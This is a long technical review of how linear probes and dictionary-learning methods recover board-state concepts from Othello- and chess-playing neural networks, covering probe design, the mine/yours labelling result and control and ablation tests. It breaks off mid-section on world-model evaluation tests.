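# Linear probes and unsupervised dictionary learning for finding concepts in chess and Othello networks

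## Game-playing networks and the concepts sought inside them

Interpretability research tries to find out what a trained neural network computes between its input and its output. Networks that play chess or Othello are standard subjects for this research because people already have good terms for what happens in those games, and a program can check whether a term applies to a position. Most of this work uses linear probes or sparse autoencoders. A linear probe starts from a concept the researcher has chosen, such as "the player to move has a knight on f3", and learns from labelled positions to read that concept off the network's internal numbers. A sparse autoencoder learns without labels to split the same numbers into a large set of recurring parts, and the researcher then looks at when each part is active and tries to work out what it represents. The two methods may not find the same concepts.

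### Othello in two moves

Othello players place discs, black on one side and white on the other, on an 8×8 board. The game starts with four discs in the centre, and Black moves first. Each move must enclose a straight, unbroken row of opposing discs (horizontal, vertical or diagonal) between the new disc and another disc of the same colour. The player then flips all the enclosed discs. Under the World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello*, a player who has no such move forfeits the turn, and the game ends when neither side can move. The player with more discs wins.

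The Federation's sample game opens like this. Only the middle of the board appears here, and every other square is empty.

```
     start         Black C4       White C3
    C D E F        C D E F        C D E F
3   . . . .        . . . .        W . . .
4   . W B .        B B B .        B W B .
5   . B W .        . B W .        . B W .
6   . . . .        . . . .        . . . .
```

Black opens on C4, trapping the white disc on D4 between C4 and the black disc on E4, so D4 turns black. White replies on C3, trapping D4 diagonally between C3 and the white disc on E5, so D4 turns white again. The written record of this game, "C4, C3", doesn't mention D4, even though its disc has changed colour twice.

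A list of moves shows directly which squares are full, but working out the discs' colours requires tracking the flips. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) sort illegal moves into three kinds: those onto an occupied square, those that flank nothing, and those that would have been legal for the other player. The move list alone is enough to detect the first kind, but the other two also require tracking the flips. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that a simple linear decoder that captures the placement of the discs but none of the flips labels 76% or 80% of squares correctly, depending on the labelling scheme, while a program that replays the moves labels 100% correctly.

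### Networks that receive moves and networks that receive the board

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on sequences of Othello moves. It is a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, and its only task is to predict the next move from the moves so far. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square outside the central four. The tokens are index numbers, so nothing in the input indicates that C4 is next to D4, or that there is a board at all. The 20 million training games consist of random legal moves, so the model can learn which moves are legal but not strategy.

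It learned legality well. The model's top-ranked move was illegal 0.01% of the time on games outside the training set, against 93.29% for the same network before training. Memorised games cannot explain this: Li and colleagues removed every game that opens with C5, a quarter of the game tree, trained again, and got an error rate of 0.02%. A harsher measure adds up all the probability that the model puts on illegal moves, and by that measure Cao and colleagues find a weakness late in the game, with the total reaching 7.1% at move 58. (Li and colleagues also trained a version on championship games, about 112,000 of them. It did worse, with 5.17% illegal top moves, and "Othello-GPT" here means the model trained on random games.)

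Chess-GPT is the chess counterpart, introduced in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024). It has the same architecture and was trained on 16 million human games from Lichess, as plain text, one character at a time. The move "Nf3" is therefore three tokens, which give the piece and its destination but not its starting square. The 8-layer model makes legal moves 99.6% of the time and won 46% of its games against the lowest level of the chess engine Stockfish 16. Unlike the random Othello games, these games were played by people trying to win, so the model can learn more from them than which moves are legal.

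Both models are trained only to predict the next token, and tracking the board is one way to do that well. Finding a representation of the board inside such a model is therefore a real result, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents Othello-GPT as the best-known example.

DeepMind's AlphaZero, by contrast, learned chess by playing against itself, and its network receives the position directly. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) describes the input as a stack of 119 grids of 8×8 numbers, which cover the current position and the seven before it. The first twelve grids mark where each type of piece stands, first for the side to move and then for the opponent. "My knight is on f3" is therefore a single number in the input, and finding it again a few layers later shows only that the network kept it. The concepts worth looking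 for are those the input does not spell out, such as whether a king is safe, whether a piece is pinned, or what the opponent threatens.

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine modeled on AlphaZero, and its recent versions are transformers. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the part that proposes moves, which reached a Lichess rating above 2600 even without the search that normally runs on top of it. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) presents a network of the same name that predicts the move a human of a given rating would play, including blunders, so it takes both players' ratings as input alongside the board.

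| Network | Input | Training games | Layers | Activation at one layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello-GPT | moves, one token each | 20 million random legal games | 8 | 512 numbers per move |
| Chess-GPT | game text, one token per character | 16 million human games | 8 | 512 numbers per character |
| AlphaZero | current board and the seven before | self-play | 20 | 8×8×256 = 16,384 numbers |
| Leela Chess Zero | current board | self-play | 15 | one vector per square |
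| Maia-2 | current board and two ratings | human online games | convolutional blocks, then 2 transformer blocks | 1,024 numbers |

### Activations, directions and superposition

The last column needs some explaining. A network processes its input in layers, and each layer turns one set of numbers into another. The vector of numbers at one layer for one input position is the activation. In a transformer a layer does not replace the vector that it receives but adds something to it. If $x_{l-1}$ is the vector that goes into layer $l$ and $g_l$ is what the layer computes, then

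$$x_l = x_{l-1} + g_l(x_{l-1}).$$

This running sum is the residual stream, and most of the chess and Othello studies read it at some middle layer. Othello-GPT has one such vector for each move of the game, and the vector at move 20 depends only on the first 20 moves. Leela has one for each of the 64 squares, and information can flow between squares in both directions.

A vector of 512 numbers is a point in a 512-dimensional space, and a direction $d$ in that space is a vector of length one. The product $x \cdot d$ measures how far the activation $x$ extends along $d$. Many researchers suspect that networks store concepts as directions, so that for some $d$ the product is large when my knight is on f3 and small when it is not. *Decoding Chess Mastery* (2024) calls this idea by its usual name, the linear representation hypothesis. A linear probe looks for such a direction, so it will miss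 any concept for which the hypothesis fails.

Othello-GPT is a good reason to interpret failed linear probes carefully, because the result can depend on how a concept is described. Li and colleagues used linear probes to look for black and white discs and got poor results. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same type of network for "my colour" and "opponent's colour" instead, and found a linear representation.

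The other hypothesis, called superposition, is that a network represents more concepts than its space has dimensions. A space of 512 dimensions holds at most 512 directions at right angles to each other. But chess has 12 kinds of piece (six per side) and 64 squares, which makes 768 properties of the form "this piece is on that square", not counting concepts such as pins and forks. A network could get around the limit by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular, because far more of those fit. These directions interfere with each other. If two have a cosine of 0.1, a reading along one picks up a tenth of whatever lies along the other. This is tolerable as long as few concepts are present at once, as in chess, where at most 32 of the 768 properties can be true in any position.

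The arithmetic shows why superposition would be useful to a network, but not that a given network uses it, and the 768 properties are not independent anyway, since a square holds at most one piece. Some indirect evidence comes from *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, in which Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) attribute the difficulty of interpreting individual neurons in Leela to superposition. They asked three chess players to score, from 1 to 5, how consistently a unit responds to one thing. Neurons averaged 2.05, while units from a sparse dictionary method, which tries to undo superposition, averaged 4.15. Superposition would produce a gap like that, though neurons may be hard to read for other reasons too.

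### Labels from a program

Researchers can at least begin to list the facts that a language model might track about a game, whereas nobody can list them all for ordinary text. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) argued early on that chess is a good testbed because it is simple, constrained and deterministic, and the exact state of the board is known after every move. A short program can replay a million games and record the true board, legal moves, pins and forks for every position, without human annotation.

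In this setting, a property is a function that takes a board and returns 0 or 1. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) uses the 768 piece-on-square properties for chess and 128 for Othello (two colours, 64 squares), plus a hand-picked set of strategic properties for chess. McGrath and colleagues also allow functions that return a score. They wrote 116 concepts, including forks, pins and details of pawn structure, and borrowed others from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) assembled 172 yes-or-no concepts for Maia-2.

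Some of these labels are more objective than others. The presence of a knight on f3 is indisputable, but "mobility" is a formula that an engine designer chose, and a different designer would have chosen another. If a network's activations don't match the formula, the formula itself may be the problem.

### Counting hits and misses

Suppose a detector, such as a probe or a single autoencoder unit, is meant to fire when the player to move has a knight on f3. Out of 1,000 positions, 100 have the knight there. The detector fires on 80 positions, and 60 of those have the knight on f3.

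Precision is the share of firings that are right, 60 out of 80, or 0.75. Recall is the share of knights that the detector caught, 60 out of 100, or 0.60. The F1 score is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.75 \times 0.60}{0.75 + 0.60} \approx 0.67.$$

Accuracy would overstate how good this detector is. It classifies 940 of the 1,000 positions correctly (60 with the knight and 880 without), or 94%, but a detector that never fires would have 90% accuracy and an F1 score of zero. The difference between the two measures matters a good deal because most properties of a chess position are false most of the time.

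A unit can also have perfect precision but very low recall. Lin and colleagues found one in Leela that fires on squares of the same colour as the square under the player's own king. Its precision is 100% and its recall is 8.6%, giving an F1 score of about 0.16. Whether it counts as a good detector depends on its intended use, because it is reliable when it fires, but its failure to fire is almost no evidence that the colours differ.

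All of this assumes a threshold above which the detector counts as firing. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) needs no threshold. It is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Suppose two positions with the knight score 0.9 and 0.4, and three without it score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The position with the knight scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Cao and colleagues tried to detect illegal Othello moves from the distance between the activations at consecutive moves, and got an AUROC of about 0.68. An illegal move outscored a legal one in roughly two pairs out of three, which is better than chance but weak for a detector.

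### Starting from the list or from the activations

McGrath and colleagues tried both starting points on AlphaZero. For most of the paper, they test which of a list of human concepts a probe can decode from each layer. Towards the end, they factorise the activations without using chess labels, to look for information that does not depend on concepts people already have.

Starting from a list of named concepts gives checkable answers, because one can score the same concept at every layer, or in two different networks, and compare the numbers. But this approach can only confirm or rule out concepts on the list, and a network that plays better than any human may well rely on something that no human has named. Starting from the activations could reveal such concepts, but it produces thousands of unlabelled parts, whose form depends partly on the network and partly on what the method assumes a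 part should look like.

Karvonen and colleagues still rely on a list of concepts to evaluate a dictionary. They measure how well its parts match their catalogue of board properties, and they concede that the result is sensitive to the researchers' preconceptions. A dictionary may score badly because it missed something in the network or because the network divides up the position differently from the people who wrote the catalogue, and researchers cannot tell which from the score alone.

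## How a linear probe reads the board

Linear probes on Othello-GPT detected "my disc" well but "black disc" poorly because of the simple arithmetic a probe performs.

### Training a probe for one square

The network's own weights stay frozen throughout. The researcher runs the network on many games, picks a layer, and stores the activation after each move. A separate program replays the games and labels every stored vector with the true state of one square, such as D4, at that moment. An Othello square has three possible states, so the probe has to choose among three classes. It does this with a matrix $W$ of 3 × 512 weights and three constants $b$:

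$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(Wx + b).$$

Each row of $W$ is a direction, with one weight for each of the 512 numbers in the activation $x$. Multiplying $x$ by $W$ gives one score $z_c$ per class, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities, $p_c = e^{z_c} / \sum_k e^{z_k}$. For example, scores of 2.0 for "mine", 0.5 for "yours" and −1.0 for "empty" give probabilities of 0.786, 0.175 and 0.039.

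Training minimises the cross-entropy, which for one position is $-\ln p_y$, where $y$ is the true class. In the example the loss is 0.24 if the disc is mine and 1.74 if it is yours. A step of gradient descent on that position changes each row of $W$ by

$$w_c \leftarrow w_c + \eta\,(t_c - p_c)\,x,$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size and $t_c$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. If the disc is mine, the "mine" row gains $0.214\,\eta\,x$ and the other two rows lose that amount between them. After many thousands of positions, the rows point along whatever in the activations separates the three classes most consistently.

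Reading the whole board takes 64 of these probes, with a total of 192 directions and 98,304 weights, not counting $b$. Li et al. and Nanda et al. leave $b$ out of their formulas. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) includes it and explains the geometry for a yes-or-no property. The points where $w \cdot x + b = 0$ form a flat surface perpendicular to $w$, and $b$ shifts that surface away from the origin. The probe succeeds if activations with the property lie on one side and those without it lie on the other. With three classes, only the differences between rows matter, because adding the same vector to all three rows changes every score by the same amount and leaves the probabilities unchanged. The direction that separates my discs from yours is $w_{\text{mine}} - w_{\text{yours}}$.

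The last step is to test the probe on games left out of its training. Nanda and colleagues set aside 1,000 games for this. They had 3.5 million games to train on, but the probes stopped improving after about 100,000 samples.

The probe is deliberately simple. Karvonen argues that a linear probe has too little capacity to compute the board from a list of moves, so if it reads the board accurately, the network must have already computed it. How accurate the probe must be to support this conclusion depends on what a probe could score without the network.

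### Black and white, then mine and yours

Li and colleagues labelled each square as black, white or empty. Their best linear probes, after layer 3, misclassified 20.4% of squares. Linear probes on a copy of the network with random weights misclassified between 26.7% and 28.9%, so training the network lowered the probes' error only a little.

Li and colleagues then gave the probe a hidden layer, $\mathrm{softmax}(W_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_2 x))$, where ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The error fell to 1.7% when the probe read the output of layer 7, compared with 26.2% for the same kind of probe at the same layer of the untrained network. They concluded that the trained network does represent the board, but not in a simple linear form.

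Nanda and colleagues relabelled the discs for the same network. On Black's turns they called black discs "mine" and white discs "yours", and on White's turns they did the reverse. Linear probes with these labels reached 99.6% accuracy. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, got almost the same result on an 8-layer model that they trained themselves, and they tested both labellings at every layer. The table compares their linear probes with the non-linear ones of Li and colleagues.

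| After layer | Linear, black/white/empty | Non-linear, black/white/empty | Linear, mine/yours/empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.7% | 88.7% | 90.8% |
| 2 | 75.8% | 92.5% | 94.8% |
| 3 | 75.7% | 95.2% | 97.1% |
| 4 | 75.7% | 96.6% | 98.3% |
| 5 | 75.6% | 97.6% | 99.1% |
| 6 | 75.4% | 98.2% | 99.5% |
| 7 | 74.9% | 98.3% | 99.5% |
| 8 | 74.9% | 95.4% | 99.5% |

With the right labels, the linear probe outperforms the more powerful nonlinear probe at every layer. The two columns come from different training runs, but Nanda and colleagues found the same ordering on a single network.

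The flat 75% in the first column suggests that the black/white probes had learned very little about colour. About 47% of squares are empty over the course of a game, and empty squares are easy to recognise. Nanda and colleagues could tell them from occupied ones 98.9% of the time after the attention step of the first layer. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc at random would score about 73.5%. *How High Is 0.6?* reaches a similar conclusion by a different method. It reports 74.5% for black/white and 98.6% for mine/yours, and attributes the black/white score entirely to where discs have been placed, ignoring flips.

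### Why a linear probe cannot convert one labelling into the other

The labels matter so much because a linear probe, unlike a person, can't determine which discs are black from which discs are mine and which colour I am playing.

Take an occupied square. Let $m$ be +1 if the disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let $s$ be +1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. There are four cases:

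| Disc | $m$ | To move | $s$ | $m \cdot s$ | Colour of the disc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mine | +1 | Black | +1 | +1 | black |
| mine | +1 | White | −1 | −1 | white |
| yours | −1 | Black | +1 | −1 | white |
| yours | −1 | White | −1 | +1 | black |

The disc is black exactly when the product $m \cdot s$ is +1. Logicians call this kind of function an exclusive-or, since knowing either input alone says nothing about the answer. Now suppose that some linear score $\alpha m + \beta s + \gamma$ were positive for every black disc and negative for every white one. The two black cases would require

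$$\alpha + \beta + \gamma > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad -\alpha - \beta + \gamma > 0,$$

and adding these gives $\gamma > 0$. The two white cases would require

$$\alpha - \beta + \gamma < 0 \quad\text{and}\quad -\alpha + \beta + \gamma < 0,$$

which add up to $\gamma < 0$. No choice of weights satisfies both. So if a network stores $m$ along one direction and $s$ along another, and never stores their product, a linear probe for "black" will fail even though the activation contains everything needed to answer.

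A hidden layer removes the obstacle. For values of ±1,

$$m \cdot s = \mathrm{ReLU}(m + s) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-m - s) - 1,$$

so two hidden units per square are enough to do the conversion. This is probably how the non-linear probes of Li and colleagues succeeded. If so, they were right that the board was there, but part of the non-linearity that they found was in their own probe.

Mine/yours coding suits the game because, as Hazineh and colleagues point out, whether a move is legal depends on which discs are the mover's own, whatever their colour. A network that codes discs this way can apply one rule on every turn, while black/white coding would require two. The attention heads, which are the parts of a transformer that copy information from earlier moves to the current one, offer some independent support for mine/yours coding. Nanda and colleagues found heads that attend only to the current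 player's earlier moves, and others that attend only to the opponent's. In the model of Hazineh and colleagues, these two types make up over 99% of the heads in layers 3 and 4.

### What else the probes can read

Hazineh and colleagues also trained smaller models, with as few as one layer and one attention head. Even the smallest made legal moves about 95% of the time, and linear probes on a one-layer model read the board about as well as probes on the first layer of the 8-layer model. However, when they edited the activations, they found that the one-layer model's moves did not depend on this information in the way the deeper models' moves did.

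Linear probes can detect which discs the latest move flipped, as well as what each square contains. Nanda and colleagues trained probes to detect flips, and the F1 score rose from 0.75 at the earliest point they measured to a peak of 0.97. This surprised them because a list of flips would be most useful to a program that updates the board one move at a time, and an eight-layer transformer cannot carry out 60 such updates in sequence.

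Researchers can also trace a linear direction back through the network. "Empty" is the simplest case, because a square stops being empty when somebody plays there and never becomes empty again. Nanda and colleagues took the vector for a move such as A4, worked out what the first layer's attention heads write into the residual stream when they attend to that move, and compared the result with the probe's direction for "A4 is empty". The cosine similarity averaged −0.862 over the 60 playable squares. The "empty" direction is therefore close to the reverse of a "this square has been played" signal, which the network gets almost directly from its input.

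A network might hold several copies of the board along different directions, in which case a probe would find only one of them. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) tests for this. Probes on the residual stream after layer 5 were 99.4% accurate. The researchers then deleted the part of each activation that lies along a square's two difference directions and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe scored 33%, the same as guessing at random among three classes. Always answering "empty" would score higher on ordinary positions, so the paper presumably weights the three classes equally. The residual stream at that layer therefore seems to hold no second copy that a linear probe could read.

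### The same method on chess text

Karvonen applied the procedure to Chess-GPT. A chess square has 13 possible states, the 12 kinds of piece plus empty, so each probe has 512 × 13 weights. Each character of the game text is a token, so a single move produces several activations. Karvonen trained one set of 64 probes to read the board at White's moves and another at Black's.

There are two sets of probes because Karvonen adopted mine/yours coding from Nanda and colleagues. Like Othello-GPT, Chess-GPT predicts both sides' moves in turn with the same weights, so the exclusive-or problem can arise. Splitting the probes by side holds $s$ constant within each set. In the set for White's moves, "white knight" and "my knight" are the same label, and a linear probe can learn it under either name.

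The best probes, trained on 10,000 games and tested on another 10,000, classified 99.1% of squares correctly in the 8-layer model and 99.6% in a 16-layer version, compared with 75.0% and 74.7% in untrained networks. The Othello work had left it unclear whether probes would do this well on a network trained on human games, because its clearest results came from random games. On the network that Li and colleagues trained on championship games, even non-linear probes had an error rate of at least 9.4%. Karvonen suspected that this network was trained on too few games. Chess-GPT was trained on about 120 times as many human games, and its results support that explanation, although this isn't a controlled test because it compares chess with Othello.

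A linear probe read the board most accurately after layer 6 in the 8-layer model, but did not reach similar accuracy until layer 12 in the 16-layer model. This would be unexpected if networks worked out the board as early as possible and used their remaining layers to choose a move.

Karvonen also probed for player strength, which isn't shown on the board. A linear probe classified White's rating as below 1550 or above 2050, using positions from turns 25 to 35. It was right 90.5% of the time on the 16-layer model and 69.3% on an untrained one. Accuracy peaked at the final layer, later than it did for the board. A player's strength helps predict their next move, so a network trained on human games can benefit from estimating it.

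### Structure among the probe directions

A standard set of Othello probes consists of 192 directions, and the training procedure does not relate the directions for one square to those for another. Any pattern among the directions may therefore reflect how the network organises the board.

Beckmann and Queloz projected the directions of Nanda and colleagues' probes onto the two dimensions in which those directions vary most. Neighbouring squares appeared next to each other, and the rows and columns of the board formed rough lines. Li and colleagues had seen a similar layout in three dimensions with their non-linear probes. They had also found a weaker, more jumbled version in probes trained on random projections of the move list. Those probes involved no trained network, so part of the pattern may come from the games themselves or from the way probes learn.

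Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, built this kind of structure into the probe. Their probe has one vector $r_s$ for each square and one vector $f_c$ for each of the three states, which they call colours. A linear map $M$ turns the activation into a small matrix $B$, and the score for "square $s$ has colour $c$" is

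$$z_{s,c} = r_s^{\top} B f_c, \qquad B = M(x).$$

The name comes from the tensor product, which here is the table of all products between the entries of $r_s$ and those of $f_c$. The probe is still linear because $B$ is a linear function of $x$, so each score is a weighted sum of the activation's entries. It is more restricted than an ordinary linear probe because its 192 directions are all built from 64 square vectors and 3 colour vectors, rather than each being fitted freely.

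With 52 numbers per square and 2 per colour, the probe has 56,582 parameters, a little over half the usual 98,304, and still reaches 99% accuracy on layer 7. Two numbers per colour are the minimum because one axis separates empty from occupied squares and the other separates mine from yours. With 64 numbers per square, the probe could store every ordinary direction separately, so the factorisation would show nothing.

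Lee and colleagues then checked whether any compression of the ordinary probes would work as well. They used singular value decomposition, a standard matrix method, to approximate the 192 directions with a smaller number of shared ones. With the same number of parameters as their own probe, this approximation was only 85% accurate, and it needed 50% more parameters to get back to 99%. The split into squares and colours therefore captures something that generic compression misses.

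The square vectors also reflect the layout of the board. About 60% of their nearest neighbours belong to adjacent squares. Lee and colleagues compared the similarity of every pair of squares with the distance between them in rows and columns, and distance explained 54% of the variation. It explained only 24% when they repeated the analysis on artificial activations, in which each combination of square and colour had its own random vector and the boards came from real games. The suspicion that Li and colleagues had raised was therefore partly justified. The games and the probe produce some board-like geometry without the network, though less than Othello-GPT shows.

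This does not mean that Othello-GPT computes tensor products, and Lee and colleagues explicitly decline to claim that it does. Their method also requires the researcher to know in advance that the domain consists of squares and colours, an even stronger assumption than an ordinary probe makes.

### Networks trained on more than one game

Probe directions can also show whether a network that has learned two games stores their boards in the same way. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained transformers of the same size as Othello-GPT on ordinary Othello, on variants of it, and on equal mixtures of two games. They used three variants:

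- In NoMidFlip, a move flips only the two outermost discs of an enclosed row.
- In DelFlank, enclosed discs leave the board instead of flipping, and a move is legal if it touches one of the player's own discs.
- Iago is ordinary Othello with the tokens shuffled, so the token that means C4 in one game means some other square in the other.

Linear probes with mine/yours/empty labels could read the board in every game, though less accurately in early layers and in the mixed networks. For each mixed network, Chawla and colleagues trained one set of probes per game. They compared matching directions, such as "C3 is mine" in Othello and in the variant, both directly and after rotating one set to fit the other as closely as possible. Rotation preserves the angles between directions in a set, so a good fit means the two sets have the same internal arrangement.

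| Directions compared | Cosine, direct | Cosine after the best rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Othello and NoMidFlip | about 0.95 | slightly higher |
| Othello and DelFlank | about 0.67 | above 0.90 in most layers |
| Othello and Iago | about 0.03 | 0.98 |
| Othello and shuffled probes | about 0.03 | 0.68 |

The last row serves as a baseline, because a rotation in 512 dimensions can bring even unrelated sets of directions fairly close together. The 0.98 for Iago is still a strong result against it. The network's two boards are almost the same arrangement after a rotation, even though they look unrelated when compared directly. A probe trained on Othello could also edit the board of NoMidFlip or DelFlank nearly as well as that game's own probe.

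The same list of moves can produce different boards in Othello and NoMidFlip. The mixed network's directions for the two games differ more for squares whose contents often differ between the games, and by layer 8 the frequency of those differences accounts for 95% of the variation in how much the directions differ. The network appears to reuse one representation where it can and to separate the games only where their rules lead to different boards.

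The result was different for Othello and DelFlank. Some long lists of moves are legal in both games, but Chawla and colleagues expect at most about one in 20 million random DelFlank games to remain legal in Othello beyond move 12. On these shared lists, the Othello probe after layer 5 was about 99% accurate and the DelFlank probe only 67%, although it did well on ordinary DelFlank games. The network evidently processed the shared lists as Othello, and its representation of the DelFlank board degraded. Chawla and colleagues trained each network only once, so the exact figures might differ in another run, but the gap is large enough to matter to anyone using a probe, because a probe that is accurate on typical games may still misread the board on unusual ones.

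## What an accurate probe does not establish

A linear probe with 99% accuracy shows that a weighted sum of the activation's entries tracks a property on the games in the test set. It does not show that the network itself computes the property and uses it to predict moves, which is what researchers usually hope to conclude. A high score can have less interesting causes, and there is a test for most of them.

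### What the probe learns on its own

A probe learns from labels, so part of its score may reflect its own training rather than the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, estimate this part with a control task, which keeps the activations but replaces the labels with random ones. They probed the language model ELMo for the part of speech of each word, with 45 possible tags. For the control task, they drew a random tag for every word in the vocabulary and kept it fixed, so "dog" might count as an adverb in every sentence. Grammar doesn't help predict these labels, so the probe can only recognise each word and memorise its tag.

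Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes do the real task equally well, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can also learn an almost arbitrary assignment of tags, so its success is weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also rank layers differently from accuracy. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because individual words are easier to recognise in the first layer.

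*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as the check on a probe's accuracy, but selectivity has known weaknesses. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74% on a control task even though other tests suggested it was the most selective of those compared. It questions the assumption that control accuracy comes from the probe alone. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, adds that control tasks suit properties of single words and that it is less clear how to extend them to anything larger.

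More recent work adapts the idea to sequences. *Refit the Probe* (2026) studies networks that track a changing state, such as the nesting of brackets, and uses complete histories taken from other sequences as control labels. The control probes did no better than guessing from the position in the sequence alone (24% for brackets), while the real probes reached 100%. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) gets a similar effect by shuffling labels only among activations from the same position. An Othello version would pair the activations from one game with the boards from another. The control probe could then learn how full the board tends to be at move 20, but nothing specific to an individual game.

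### What the move list already gives away

Borrowed boards would not reveal that a probe is reading something simpler that correlates with the board. In Othello, the obvious candidate is which player placed the disc on each square, ignoring later flips. Pranjal Garg tests for this in *How High Is 0.6?* by comparing each probe's score with a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the accuracy a decoder reaches from a simple description of the input, without the network. The ceiling is the accuracy the full input allows, which for Othello is exactly 1 because the moves determine the board. Garg calls the distance between them the headroom.

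The floor depends on the description, so Garg tried three, none of which involves simulating flips. Always guessing the most common state gets 46% of squares right. The move number and the position of the square raise this to 62%, and details about the last four moves raise it to 66%. The richest description also records whether anyone has played on the square, whether it was the player to move or the opponent, and how long ago. This amounts to the board as it would look if no disc ever flipped. From it, the best decoder gets 80% of squares right with black/white labels and 81% with mine/yours labels.

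Garg then compared linear probes on this placement data with linear probes on the activations of Othello-GPT, the trained network that Li and colleagues released. Garg used 1,000 random games, held out a fifth of them for testing, and trained one probe for each square.

| What the linear probe reads | Black/white/empty | Mine/yours/empty |
|---|---|---|
| Disc placement only | 0.768 | 0.808 |
| Activation only | 0.745 | 0.986 |
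| Both together | 0.767 | 0.989 |

With black/white labels, the probe predicts the board slightly less accurately than a prediction based only on where the discs were placed. Adding the activations to the placement data does not improve accuracy, so this probe is no evidence that the network tracks flips.

With mine/yours labels, the activations add 18 percentage points to what disc placement provides. The share of the headroom that the probe recovers is

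$$\frac{0.986 - 0.808}{1 - 0.808} \approx 0.93.$$

Since the placement data contains everything except the flips, this is good evidence that the network has computed most of the flips' effects. A floor that also predicted likely flips would be higher and would shrink this share. But Garg's probes had only about 4,700 positions per square, and they might have scored higher with more data.

The placement data describes players relative to the one to move, so a linear decoder that predicts black/white from it has the same exclusive-or problem as a linear probe on the activations. This probably explains why the floor in the table is lower for black/white than for mine/yours, and why the difference nearly disappears with Garg's non-linear decoders.

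Even a highly accurate probe can have this problem. Garg also re-examined probes that read a chatbot user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat, with accuracies of 94% to 98%. A classifier given only the wording of the conversations scored 92% to 98%. AlphaZero receives the board directly, so a classifier given only that input can achieve a perfect score on "my knight is on f3", and a probe of AlphaZero's activations cannot do better.

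### Looking for a second copy

A researcher who finds the direction for a square may want to delete that direction to see how the network's behavior changes. If the network also stores the information along another direction, the deletion will have little effect, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the network does not depend on the information. *Refit the Probe* warns in its subtitle that removing a single direction "is not a necessity test".

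Singh, Wen and colleagues looked for a second copy in Othello-GPT, in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. A probe for one square has three rows of weights, but only the differences between rows affect its answer, and two of those differences determine the third. Everything the probe reads therefore lies in a plane. If $q_1$ and $q_2$ are perpendicular directions of length one in that plane, then

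$$x' = x - (x \cdot q_1)\,q_1 - (x \cdot q_2)\,q_2$$

is the activation with the plane removed. The original probe is now useless by construction, because the differences between its three scores no longer depend on the position. Its failure says nothing about the network. The informative step is to train a new probe on $x'$, which still has 510 dimensions in which a second copy could lie.

Singh and colleagues trained both probes on 50,000 games, and accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33% after they removed two directions. This is lower than one might expect, because the move number alone helps predict whether a square is empty, and some trace of it should remain after the removal. But even a somewhat higher score would have ruled out a second readable board.

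Singh and colleagues conclude that the representation is unique, but the test supports a narrower claim. Suppose two parts of a network each encode whether a disc belongs to the current player as $m = \pm 1$, so that the activation is $(m, m)$. Each training step moves the probe's weights by a multiple of the activation, so the probe learns the diagonal direction $(1, 1)$, which reads both copies. Removing that direction leaves $(0, 0)$, and a new probe cannot recover $m$. The test rules out a linear copy that survives the removal at one layer, but it doesn't show how many parts of the network encoded the information or rule out a non-linear copy.

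### The same board by another route

A probe can read the board accurately even if the network's predictions do not depend on the board in a consistent way. Consider the opening C4, C3, D3. The same moves in the order D3, C3, C4 lead to an identical position:

```
    C D E F
3   W B . .
4   B B B .
5   . B W .
```

In both cases, White moves next and has only two legal moves, C5 and E3. A network that uses the board state should predict the same continuations after either opening, while one that has memorised common sequences might predict E3 after one opening but not the other.

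*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) builds two tests on this idea. The tests count a move as accepted if the model gives it a probability above a small threshold, and they look at continuations several moves long.

- The compression test takes two sequences that lead to the same state. The pair scores 1 if the model accepts the same continuations after both and 0 if it finds any difference.
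- The distinction test takes sequences that lead to different states and looks for the shortest continuations that are legal in one state but not in the other. Recall is the share of these that the model tells apart, and precision is the share of the model's own distinctions that are correct.

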